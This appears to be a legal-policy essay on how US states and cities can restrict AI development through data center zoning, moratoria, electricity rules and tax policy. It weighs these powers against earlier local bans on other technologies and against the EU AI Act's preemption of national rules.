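States and cities have firmer legal authority over where companies build data centers, and how those buildings get electricity, than over AI itself. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), and judges usually accept a zoning rule that has a plausible link to public health, safety or welfare. States also regulate retail electricity sales.

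A data center stays in one place, so a rule about it doesn't control commerce elsewhere, and a limit on its noise doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Federal politicians have also been more willing to leave data centers to the states. President Trump's order on state AI laws told his advisers not to propose overriding most state rules on data center infrastructure. But land-use law covers buildings and their effects on neighbors, so it gives a city only a crude way to control what the computers inside do.

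### What the tools can do

A city can use zoning to confine data centers to industrial districts, require a hearing for each one, or prohibit them. It can also limit their height, water use and noise. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists two more options: setbacks and minimum distances from other buildings.

A cap on electrical capacity comes closest to limiting AI. Suppose a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A 50-megawatt data center could run about 36,000 of these chips and would need almost eleven months for a training run of 10^27 operations. At 20 megawatts, the same run would take more than two years. A cap would therefore slow the largest runs without forbidding them, and it would weaken as chips became more efficient. A developer could also split a run among several sites.

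State utility commissions can change the price and terms of electricity. In 2025, Ohio's commission required new data centers above 25 megawatts in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had reserved, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. The utility's pending requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the dropped requests were probably speculative, since developers often ask for power in several places before choosing one.

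States can also withdraw tax breaks. These cost some states more than $1 billion a year, and nine states were considering repeal in 2026, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026). Repeal is legally simple because companies have no general right to a tax break, although a state may have to honor one it promised by contract. A developer willing to pay the full tax could still build.

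### The moratoria of 2026

A data center moratorium temporarily stops a government from accepting or approving applications to build. Most local moratoria on new development last 6 to 12 months while officials study the effects and write permanent rules, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026).

In spring 2026, Oklahoma City banned data center development until the end of the year, about a month after Tulsa passed a similar moratorium, according to Unicorn Riot's *Trump's AI National Policy Framework*. News From The States reported six-month pauses in Camden County, Georgia, and Bloomington, Illinois (not the Indiana city that voted to ban superintelligence). Huron County, Michigan, adopted a three-year pause, while Cheyenne, Wyoming, declined to adopt a one-year pause.

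The Minneapolis city council passed data center regulations, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them and the council failed to override him. The council then moved to fast-track new rules, according to CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step*. The article describes a new deal that would keep data centers downtown and cap their size, without a council vote on each project.

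On April 14, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026). New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more on June 4, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Instead of acting on the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a milder executive order on July 14. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* predicted that she would veto the bill by the end of the year.

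Hochul's order tells the state's environmental department to stop reviewing incomplete applications from data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts. The pause lasts while another agency studies their environmental effects. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order doesn't affect local permits, and it exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* notes that Empire AI, a research computing consortium, is exempt too. A governor can direct state agencies without a new statute, but a developer might argue that Hochul can't suspend the deadlines existing statutes set for permit decisions.

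On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and main grid operator to audit all data centers seeking to connect to the grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). He told them to stop approving connections until the audit was done (Webb 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Abbott signed the 2015 law that overrode Denton's fracking ban, so his order doesn't suggest that Texas now favors local control. Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits after a ban on projects involving state land (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

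| Place | What the government paused | Legal basis | Known legal outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City | Data center development, to the end of 2026 | City land-use power | No known ruling |
| Nashville | Data center permits, July 21 to December 1 | City land-use power | Federal judge dismissed a challenge, but the company could try again |
| Logan County, Illinois | Data center applications, for 12 months from May | County zoning power | Local state's attorney declared it invalid |
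| Hill County, Texas | Data center construction | Disputed | County repealed it after a lawsuit |
| Imperial County, California | New data centers, as an emergency measure | State law on emergency moratoria | Court struck it down |
| New York | State environmental permits at 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year | Governor's order to state agencies | No known ruling |
| Texas | Grid connections for data centers, until audits finish | Governor's order to regulators and the grid operator | No known ruling |

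Counts of local moratoria vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, identified 54 in July, according to S&P Global. In August the National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a pause or permanent ban, and most had succeeded, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Bommarito had listed 222 by April, but only 148 were in force, and some covered solar farms, wind farms, batteries or cryptocurrency mining.

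*Data Center Constructions in the United States*, a November 2026 study that uses a later version of Bommarito's inventory, provides the broadest count. It includes 617 dated local restrictions from January 2017 to October 2026 that explicitly name data centers. The total is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many restrictions are in force now.

Lawmakers in fifteen states introduced statewide moratorium bills in the 2025–26 session, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by the North Dakota Legislature (2026). Only Maine's and New York's legislatures appear to have passed one, and neither bill seems to have become law.

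### How long can a pause last?

Some states limit local moratoria by statute. California lets a city or county adopt a 45-day emergency pause by a four-fifths vote and extend it to a total of two years. New Jersey forbids most development moratoria and allows at most six months even when there is a clear and imminent danger to health. Huron County's three-year pause would be too long in either state.

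California also requires evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that a court struck down Imperial County's moratorium in September because the county hadn't provided enough. The county had wanted time to study large data centers. It is writing a new moratorium, and the disputed project still needs an environmental review, so the ruling may delay the county's plans more than it helps the developer.

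Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use the time to gather data and improve transparency. That is also good legal advice, because a county that is writing rules can explain why it needs a pause and when the pause should end.

### Counties without the power to pause

A local government also needs authority from its state. Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, have no general zoning power. After Hill County adopted the state's first county-level data center moratorium, a developer sued in federal court on May 27. The *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) accused the county judge and two commissioners of voting for a measure the county had no legal power to adopt. The developer sought $100 million, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026).

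By June 10 the county had repealed the pause and adopted new approval procedures, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). No court had ruled against the county, but a small county can hardly risk a judgment of that size.

Logan County, Illinois, also lost its data center moratorium without a court ruling. After the local state's attorney declared it invalid, officials prepared to consider a $5 billion data center as soon as August, according to Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*.

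A state can also take away local authority over data centers outright. West Virginia forbids counties and cities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", as The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* notes. A right-to-compute law could limit local rules less directly.

### Projects that are already under way

A developer can gain a vested right, which is a right to finish a project under the rules that applied when it reached a certain stage. The stage varies by state. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a developer had no vested right to construct buildings because it had no building permit, even though it had spent about $2 million preparing the land. Indiana generally applies the rules in force when a developer files its application, and protects the project from later changes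 for at least three years. Bloomington, Indiana, would therefore have to adopt limits before a company applied.

North Carolina lets applicants choose between old and new rules in some cases. The company ECO TIP invoked that protection when it sued Chatham County over its data center moratorium, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). ECO TIP also asked for damages and an exemption for its project.

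A few days can matter a lot to a data center project, as in Nashville. In July the developer DC BLOX bought land near the city's zoo for $23 million and applied for permits. On July 21 the Metro Council passed a moratorium, according to Akers in *DC BLOX Sues Metro Over Data Center Moratorium*. At the end of the month the council adopted zoning rules that forbid a data center on the site.

DC Blox sued in August, arguing that its right had vested and that the city was holding up the company's application while still processing another data center's, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026).

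Even the city's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, thought the old rules applied. He had classified the proposal as a warehouse after receiving floor plans on July 17, and the old rules allowed warehouses there. Councilmember Courtney Johnston objected that under that approach, developers could "draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). Hargis's approach is easier to apply, but Johnston's objection is reasonable because a city that announces new limits may receive a rush of incomplete applications.

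In October a federal judge dismissed DC BLOX's suit, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming, but did so without prejudice, which allows it to sue again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The judge also refused to block the moratorium in the meantime (Byrom 2026, *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*). The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that such moratoria are lawful.

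The moratorium ended on December 1. Two days later, the city's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that DC BLOX can't build under the old rules, according to *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (Montesinos, 2026), so the permanent rules now matter more to the company than the moratorium did.

### When a pause becomes a taking

Landowners may also demand compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe had not automatically taken the owners' property, because land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. Courts must use the *Penn Central* balancing test, as they do for most other restrictions on property. The Court added that pauses longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

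Nashville's pause of just over four months therefore looks safe, while Huron County's is more open to challenge. Most data center developers would have a weak claim in any case, because they could usually sell the land or use it for something else.

A pause with no end date carries more risk. In August the Sixth Circuit ruled in a Nashville case unrelated to data centers. The city had put an indefinite hold on an owner's permit application, and the owner alleged that this made the land worthless for resale and cost it millions of dollars, according to inversecondemnation's *ca6 takings claim ripe when govt kiboshed permit application* (2026). The court reversed the dismissal of the case because the claims were ready for a judge to consider, but it did not decide that the city owed anything, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). A city could face similar claims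 if it halts data centers until scientists agree that AI is safe, because that might never happen.

### Federal land and interstate electricity

Local zoning can't stop the federal government from building a data center on its own land. A private company using federal land has less protection from state and local rules. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit for a private mine in a national forest, but it assumed the state couldn't decide the land's basic use. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, which gives developers an alternative if local governments refuse them.

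A project can also lose federal approval. Solis (2026) reported in *Federal judge halts data center construction on Nevada public land* that a federal administrative court temporarily revoked authorization for a huge data center project near Boulder City.

Federal law also divides control of electricity. A state may set a special retail rate for data centers, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) governs interstate transmission and wholesale prices. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a power plant a different price from the one set in a federally regulated wholesale market. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to take control of how users drawing more than 20 megawatts connect to interstate transmission lines. Such a rule could displace some state limits on connections but wouldn't override a city's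 zoning.

Texas has unusual freedom to set electricity rules because its main grid has few links to other states, and FERC doesn't regulate most of its wholesale market. Abbott's halt therefore faces less risk from federal law than a similar order would in Indiana.

### Do these limits stop AI or only move it?

When one city limits data centers, developers mostly build them elsewhere. Several large states acting together could slow AI development, but the available figures don't show by how much.

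Local opposition blocked or delayed data center projects worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. New York's order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Abbott's order could delay about 300 large projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). These figures don't measure lost computing power, because a project blocked in one county still counts even if the developer builds in the next. Many data centers also do work unrelated to frontier AI.

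Unicorn Riot reported that nearly half of the AI data centers planned for 2026 had faced delay or cancellation. It blamed supply chain problems as well as local restrictions, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of moratoria alone.

Developers still have many places to choose from. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* counts 445 counties with a restriction, about 14 percent of counties and their equivalents. That percentage probably understates the obstacle, because a large training cluster needs far more power than most counties can offer. Aton (2026) also points out in *Coming to a county near you* that differing local rules add time and expense, and that companies find it hard to lobby hundreds of local governments.

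Delay alone may not cost enough to change a developer's plans. In May a Minnesota judge halted a $1 billion Google project after an environmental group questioned whether its environmental review was adequate. The builder estimated that delays could cost it about $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. Five million dollars is only half a percent of the project's price, although losing a year could do much more harm to a frontier developer racing its competitors.

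Moratoria also leave most existing data centers running. A developer can keep training models in them and may be able to install faster chips. If Texas wanted to prevent training runs of 10^27 operations, a halt to new grid connections would be a poor substitute for the training ban.

### When a land-use rule is really an AI rule

Zoning is legally safer than a direct ban on AI, but officials could lose that advantage if they write a zoning rule to stop AI. States give cities zoning power to manage the use of land, and a data center that trains a frontier model can make the same noise as one that stores films. If a city banned only the first, it would have trouble justifying the difference as land-use policy. A developer would call the city's stated concern about noise a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one.

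Such a rule would also raise legal problems that ordinary zoning avoids. In California, SB 53 would probably override a city's ban on frontier training clusters if the city adopted it to prevent a catastrophe, and the draft Great American AI Act could displace such bans nationwide. A limit on noise or water use that covered every large industrial building would be much harder to challenge under either measure.

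A zoning rule can survive in court even if some councilmembers supported it because they fear superintelligence. Courts usually ask only whether an ordinary zoning rule has a legitimate basis, though they sometimes examine a legislature's motive more closely. Evidence about power shortages or noise would therefore help a city defend its rule, but a record that discussed only human extinction would do little to justify a noise limit.

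New York's exemptions raise a milder version of this problem. A 60-megawatt university data center strains the grid as much as a commercial one of the same size, so Hochul's order doesn't match environmental effects exactly. The state can reasonably answer that research and medical care bring public benefits worth the strain. It would have more trouble defending an order that exempted every commercial data center except those training frontier models.

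## What happened when states and cities restricted earlier technologies?

States and cities have restricted new technologies before, and some of those restrictions have lasted for decades. Whether they survived depended largely on what federal law already covered and, in some cases, on the reasons officials gave. No earlier case exactly matches a ban on advanced AI. One city's rules for genetic research come closest to a limit on developing AI, and state bans on meat grown from cells come closest to a ban on selling it.

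### Genetic research in Cambridge

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required stronger physical containment for riskier experiments, on a scale from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory had controlled access and low air pressure to keep air from flowing out, and a P4 laboratory added air locks and showers. The guidelines bound researchers who took federal money, but not private companies.

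Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted the city to ban the research altogether. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 on July 7, 1976, for a three-month pause. *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by the activist group Science for the People, described the pause as a "good faith" moratorium that covered only the higher-risk experiments, known as P3 and P4. The council therefore seems to have relied on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to cooperate, rather than on penalties. Lower-risk work continued at both universities, although the activists thought it might be just as dangerous.

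The council later extended the pause. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports a four-month extension, while the same newspaper's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports three months. Four months fits the dates better, because the council adopted permanent rules on February 7, 1977, exactly seven months after the first vote.

In the meantime, a board of residents studied the risks. The board had seven members, according to Cambridge Day, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The council voted 9 to 0 to turn their recommendations into an ordinance. Even Vellucci voted for it, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported.

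The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, including those without federal funding. It also went further than the guidelines. Laboratories had to try to detect whether altered organisms were surviving in their workers' intestines, and they had to report unusual illnesses to the city. P3 experiments had to use weakened organisms that NIH had certified, and anything riskier was illegal. A new city committee reviewed each proposal and could visit the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the facility.

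The council also guarded against NIH weakening its own rules. If NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the change needed approval from the city's committee. A later version, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), would keep the last NIH guidelines in force locally even if NIH abolished them. A city or state could likewise make the current voluntary federal guidance on AI binding and keep it in force if a later administration withdrew it.

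Nobody seems to have challenged the ordinance in court. According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard instead pressed for federal control of the standards, largely because of its friction with the city. Congress never passed a law that displaced Cambridge's rules.

A later case suggests that the city would have had a good chance in court. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld Cambridge's 1984 ban on testing chemical warfare agents, relying on a state statute that lets local health officials forbid activities that may harm residents. Experts had found an accidental release unlikely but not impossible, and the court held that this made the need for the ban "fairly debatable", which was enough to uphold it. To win, the testing company, Arthur D. Little, had to show that no conceivable ground supported the ban. Kahn's *Mass. Court Upholds City Nerve Gas Ban* reports that the company lost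 and was to stop its experiments. One justice objected that the court's standard put almost no limit on officials. Such a lenient standard would help a city defend AI restrictions based on fear of an unlikely disaster, provided its own state had given it similar power.

The DNA rules would be hard to adapt to AI. Cambridge used experts' existing risk scale, and an inspector could see whether a laboratory had the required equipment. No comparable official scale exists for AI models. Cambridge could also control the research by regulating the laboratory where it happened, but an AI researcher in Bloomington can run an experiment on a computer in Texas. A city could still apply similar rules to a training cluster inside its limits, if its state allowed it.

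The ordinance didn't drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the industry's main centers. This should somewhat reassure people who share Mayor Thomson's worry about investment in Bloomington. But Cambridge banned only the riskiest experiments, and companies had a strong reason to stay near Harvard and MIT anyway.

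### California's nuclear moratorium

Cambridge could openly regulate for safety because no federal law prevented it. California had less freedom with nuclear power because the federal government licenses reactors and controls their safety. States decide whether they need a plant and whether it makes economic sense.

In 1976 California's legislature halted new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. It passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear plants because of the danger to the state's land and people. Voters rejected Proposition 15 that June. Two utilities sued over the moratorium in 1978, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempted it.

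The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Writing for seven justices, Byron White said that the federal government had "occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from a few powers it had expressly given to the states. Federal law would therefore have preempted a moratorium based on fear of radiation, even though the Atomic Energy Act did not require California to allow new plants.

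California won because it gave an economic reason. Spent fuel was piling up at reactors because there was nowhere to send it. A plant that ran out of storage might have to shut down, which would make nuclear power an unpredictable investment. A legislative committee had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The utilities replied that the cost of a disposal method didn't matter under the statute, and that related state laws referred to safety. Justice White declined to search for a hidden motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and California could in any case have blocked each plant individually on economic grounds.

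Somewhat oddly, if two states passed identical moratoria, only the one that gave an economic reason would keep it. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, would have let a state refuse nuclear plants for any reason, including "fear of a core meltdown". He thought Congress had made nuclear power available to the states without forcing them to accept it.

The utilities also argued that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power. White agreed, but wrote that Congress did not want it promoted "at all costs". He also saw no conflict with federal licensing, because a license doesn't compel a utility to build a plant. A state could use the same reasoning against a developer that held a federal permit for a large training run. But it might need a reason other than safety, since White thought that if a state found nuclear power too dangerous, it would contradict the federal finding.

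The Court let the utilities challenge the moratorium before they had applied to build anything. A plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before it notified the state that it intended to apply. A developer planning a large cluster in Texas could probably challenge an AI training ban just as early.

### When judges ask why a state acted

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). Virginia bans uranium mining, which federal law does not regulate on private land. A company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit argued that the state's real aim was to prevent the later steps of milling the ore and storing the radioactive waste, whose safety federal law does regulate. Six justices voted to uphold the ban, but no opinion had a majority.

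| Justices | Should a court ask why Virginia banned mining? | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas, Kavanaugh | No; a court should look at what the state regulated | Uphold the ban |
| Ginsburg, Sotomayor, Kagan | No, because federal law leaves this mining alone; motive could matter for an activity it regulates | Uphold the ban |
| Roberts, Breyer, Alito | Yes; a state may not use a mining ban to control the safety of milling and waste storage | Let the company's suit continue |

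In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren*, Gorsuch worried that a motive test would encourage legislatures to resort to "secrecy and subterfuge", according to SCOTUSblog. Under such a test, courts could also uphold one state's ban and strike down another state's identical ban. Chief Justice John Roberts answered in his dissent that Virginia, unlike California in 1983, hadn't even offered a reason unrelated to radiation safety. Together, the Ginsburg and Roberts opinions had six votes for the view that motive can matter in at least some cases, so a state can't safely ignore it.

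For now, this doesn't limit state AI laws, because no federal statute occupies the field of AI safety. Texas can say openly that it is banning training runs above 10^27 operations because it considers them dangerous.

A serious accident might end that freedom. Fu and Phillips-Robins trace the creation of the independent nuclear commission partly to safety concerns after accidents such as the partial meltdown of a Michigan reactor in 1966. If an AI disaster led Congress to require a federal license for large training runs, a court might treat the safety of those runs as a field reserved for federal regulation. Texas would then need a reason other than safety for its training ban. The obvious one is electricity, but the ban is poorly suited to limiting power demand, because a developer can do 10^27 operations by drawing a lot of power for a few weeks or much less power for a year.

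A federal law that only required disclosure would probably leave safety limits to the states, unless Congress added an express preemption clause. Bullock suggests that a package of federal safety policies might reasonably preempt state laws "intended to encourage the safe development of frontier AI systems". Congress would do better to define the preempted laws by what they regulate, because a clause about intent would lead to the same arguments over motive.

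A ban on data centers could raise the issue that divided the Court in the Virginia case. Congress might license training runs but leave the location of data centers to the states, and Texas might then ban large data centers mainly to prevent training. The ban would probably survive under Gorsuch's approach, because Texas would be regulating land use. Under Roberts's approach, Texas would need a reason other than AI safety, such as strain on the power grid.

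### Bans on dimming sunlight

The nuclear cases reached the Supreme Court because utilities and a mining company had money at stake. Hardly any industry exists to defend solar geoengineering, the proposed cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by releasing particles high in the atmosphere. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances into the air for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida passed a similar ban in 2025, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Both bans also cover cloud seeding, which several western states use to increase rain or snow.

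Some supporters of these bans believed that aircraft were already secretly spraying chemicals on the public, a claim that scientists reject. The bans would probably still pass the rational basis test, because caution about an untested way of changing the climate is a legitimate reason for them.

No court appears to have ruled on either ban. Federal law requires people who modify the weather to report it but doesn't require them to have a license, so a preemption challenge would be difficult. An aircraft operator might have a better argument if a state's enforcement interfered with federal control of aviation. But the bans have probably survived so far mainly because they threatened almost no one's business, so their survival is weak evidence that they are lawful. Bloomington's ban could go unchallenged for the same reason.

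Alameda, California, stopped an experiment in 2024. Researchers from the University of Washington had been spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, now a museum, to study how the particles might brighten clouds. The city said the work violated the museum's lease. The council then refused to let it resume, even though the city's consultants had found no significant health risk. A city that leased land to a data center could likewise limit AI training in the lease, and those limits would be easier to defend than a rule that applied to everyone.

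The Tennessee and Florida bans depend on what a person is trying to do, so ordinary flights remain legal. A legislature could write an AI ban the same way, by forbidding anyone to train a model in order to create superintelligence. The state would not have to measure a model's intelligence, but a developer could say that it only wanted a better coding assistant. Some developers have publicly named superintelligence as their goal, which would help the state prove its case, but they could stop making such statements.

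### Meat grown from cells

Florida's ban on cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising or killing an animal, did lead to a lawsuit. In 2024 Florida became the first state to ban selling the meat, distributing it or making it for sale. Offenders face up to 60 days in jail, and a restaurant can lose its permit and be fined up to $5,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Justice's *Florida Cultivated Meat Ban*. Alabama passed a similar ban within a week, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit That Claims Florida's Ban on Lab-Grown*. Indiana and Texas adopted two-year bans in 2025.

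Upside Foods, a California company that makes cultivated chicken, sued Florida in August 2024 over its ban on cultivated meat, represented by the Institute for Justice. Federal agencies had already reviewed the product's safety, approved its label and cleared the company's plant. The company argued that the federal Poultry Products Inspection Act preempted the ban, because the Act stops states from adding to federal requirements for ingredients or for a plant's premises, facilities and operations. It said Florida had banned an ingredient, chicken cells grown in a laboratory.

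Judge Mark Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida refused to block the ban in October 2024 and dismissed the preemption claims on April 25, 2025. He held in the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that only the federal government could enforce the poultry act, and that the claims would fail anyway because Florida had not added to the federal requirements.

On March 23, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld Walker's refusal to block the ban. It held that a company facing prosecution can sue to stop a state from enforcing a preempted law, but that Upside was unlikely to win. The court called Florida's law a "pure product ban" that didn't regulate how the company makes its chicken, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida’s Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*. Judge Andrew Brasher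 compared the law to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, Bloomberg Law reported in *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026). The ban remains in effect, according to WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026).

This ruling would help Indiana defend its sales ban if Congress ever preempted state rules on developing AI. Florida's definition of cultivated meat depends on how a company makes it, but the court treated the law as a ban on a product. Indiana could argue that its ban on models trained with more than 10^27 operations is also a ban on a product. A developer would cite the Supreme Court's decision against California's slaughterhouse rules, which included a sales ban that controlled what happened inside the plant. The ruling also suggests that federal approval of a model's safety wouldn't automatically give a developer the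 right to sell it in every state. Congress would have to provide that right, or a court would have to find it in the statute.

Upside's other claim is that Florida violated the dormant Commerce Clause by protecting local ranchers from competitors, all of them in other states. Officials gave the company good evidence for this. Governor Ron DeSantis signed the ban behind a sign reading "Save Our Beef", and the state's agriculture commissioner promised to protect Florida's farmers. Walker found the claim plausible enough to proceed, but he also wrote that the ban might turn out not to benefit Florida's meat industry, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026). As of early December 2026, the claim appears to be undecided.

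The legally safest reason for an official to give therefore depends on the likely challenge. California needed an economic reason for its nuclear moratorium because the federal government controlled safety. Florida would do better with a health reason for its meat ban, because an economic one makes a claim like Upside's more likely. For an AI ban today, safety is the better reason. If an Indiana legislator promised to protect local software companies from Californian competitors, developers could use that promise as evidence of discrimination.

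### What the lasting restrictions had in common

| Restriction | Legal challenge | Result by early December 2026 | Closest AI rule | What helped it survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's DNA rules | None known | City kept and updated them | City limits on research or training inside its borders | No federal statute in the way; most research stayed legal |
| California's nuclear moratorium and Virginia's uranium mining ban | Federal preemption | Supreme Court upheld both | Training ban, if Congress begins to license large runs | California gave an economic reason; federal law left Virginia's mining alone |
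| Tennessee's and Florida's geoengineering bans | None known | No known ruling | City ban | Almost nobody had a reason to sue |
| Florida's cultivated meat ban | Federal preemption and the Commerce Clause | Preemption claims dismissed; Commerce Clause claim pending | Sales ban | It covers a product and doesn't tell factories how to operate |

Restrictions did best when federal law left the activity to the states, when they covered conduct inside the state or city, and when officials gave a reason the law allowed. The training ban currently has all three advantages. For a city, whether its state allows the restriction matters at least as much. State law overrode Denton's fracking ban and some of Hawaii's local crop restrictions, while Portland's limits on facial recognition have lasted.

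These examples can't show how often such restrictions survive, because they were chosen for their resemblance to an AI ban. Choosing only the Denton and Hawaii bans and Oakland's nuclear-free zone would make local bans look almost hopeless. Court records also leave out restrictions that officials dropped under threat of a lawsuit. Frontier developers have far more money at stake than a company selling cultivated chicken, so they would probably challenge a serious ban sooner and with more lawyers.

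## How do other countries divide this power?

American states have unusual freedom to restrict AI while their national government has no law on the subject. Ireland would very likely break European Union (EU) law if it adopted Indiana's sales ban, and Scotland might not have the power to adopt it. A Canadian province would be in a better position to adopt it, though for different reasons than Indiana.

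### What the EU's AI Act takes from its members

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies directly in all 27 member countries. The EU adopted it in 2024, mainly under a treaty power to harmonize national laws so that trade can flow between members. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) reprints some of the act's recitals, or introductory statements of purpose. According to the first recital, the act lets AI products cross borders freely, so member countries may not restrict how companies develop, market or use AI systems unless the act explicitly allows it. According to the third, some countries had already explored their own AI rules, and differing rules could fragment the European market.

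EU member countries may legislate on the internal market only to the extent that the EU hasn't. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, concludes that on AI safety "EU law now occupies the field". In that view, a member country can't require more or less of companies that provide AI systems than the AI Act does.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it covers nearly all AI systems. It therefore displaces national rules even for systems on which it imposes few duties. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that this displacement is probably the act's main effect.

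A country that regulated a low-risk system could cite *Philip Morris* (2016). In that case the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, read a tobacco directive as harmonizing only part of the law on packaging, which left countries free to regulate the rest. But that directive expressly covered only "certain aspects" of packaging, and the AI Act has no such general limit.

The European Union centralized more power in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* widened the European Commission's exclusive power to supervise AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission, the EU's executive, already had exclusive power to enforce the rules on the models themselves. The regulation also banned AI systems that are intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.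 In the United States, Minnesota passed a ban on similar tools.

### What the act leaves to them

Member countries keep some power over AI, mostly under the act's second article. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives the amended text.

- The act doesn't affect their powers over national security.
- They may pass laws that protect workers more strongly when employers use AI.
- The act doesn't apply to models that developers build and use only for scientific research.
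- It also doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

Countries may also set stricter limits on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office said more generally, in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, that countries can be stricter than the act but not more relaxed. Her statement is correct for remote identification, but as a general rule it contradicts the act's first recital.

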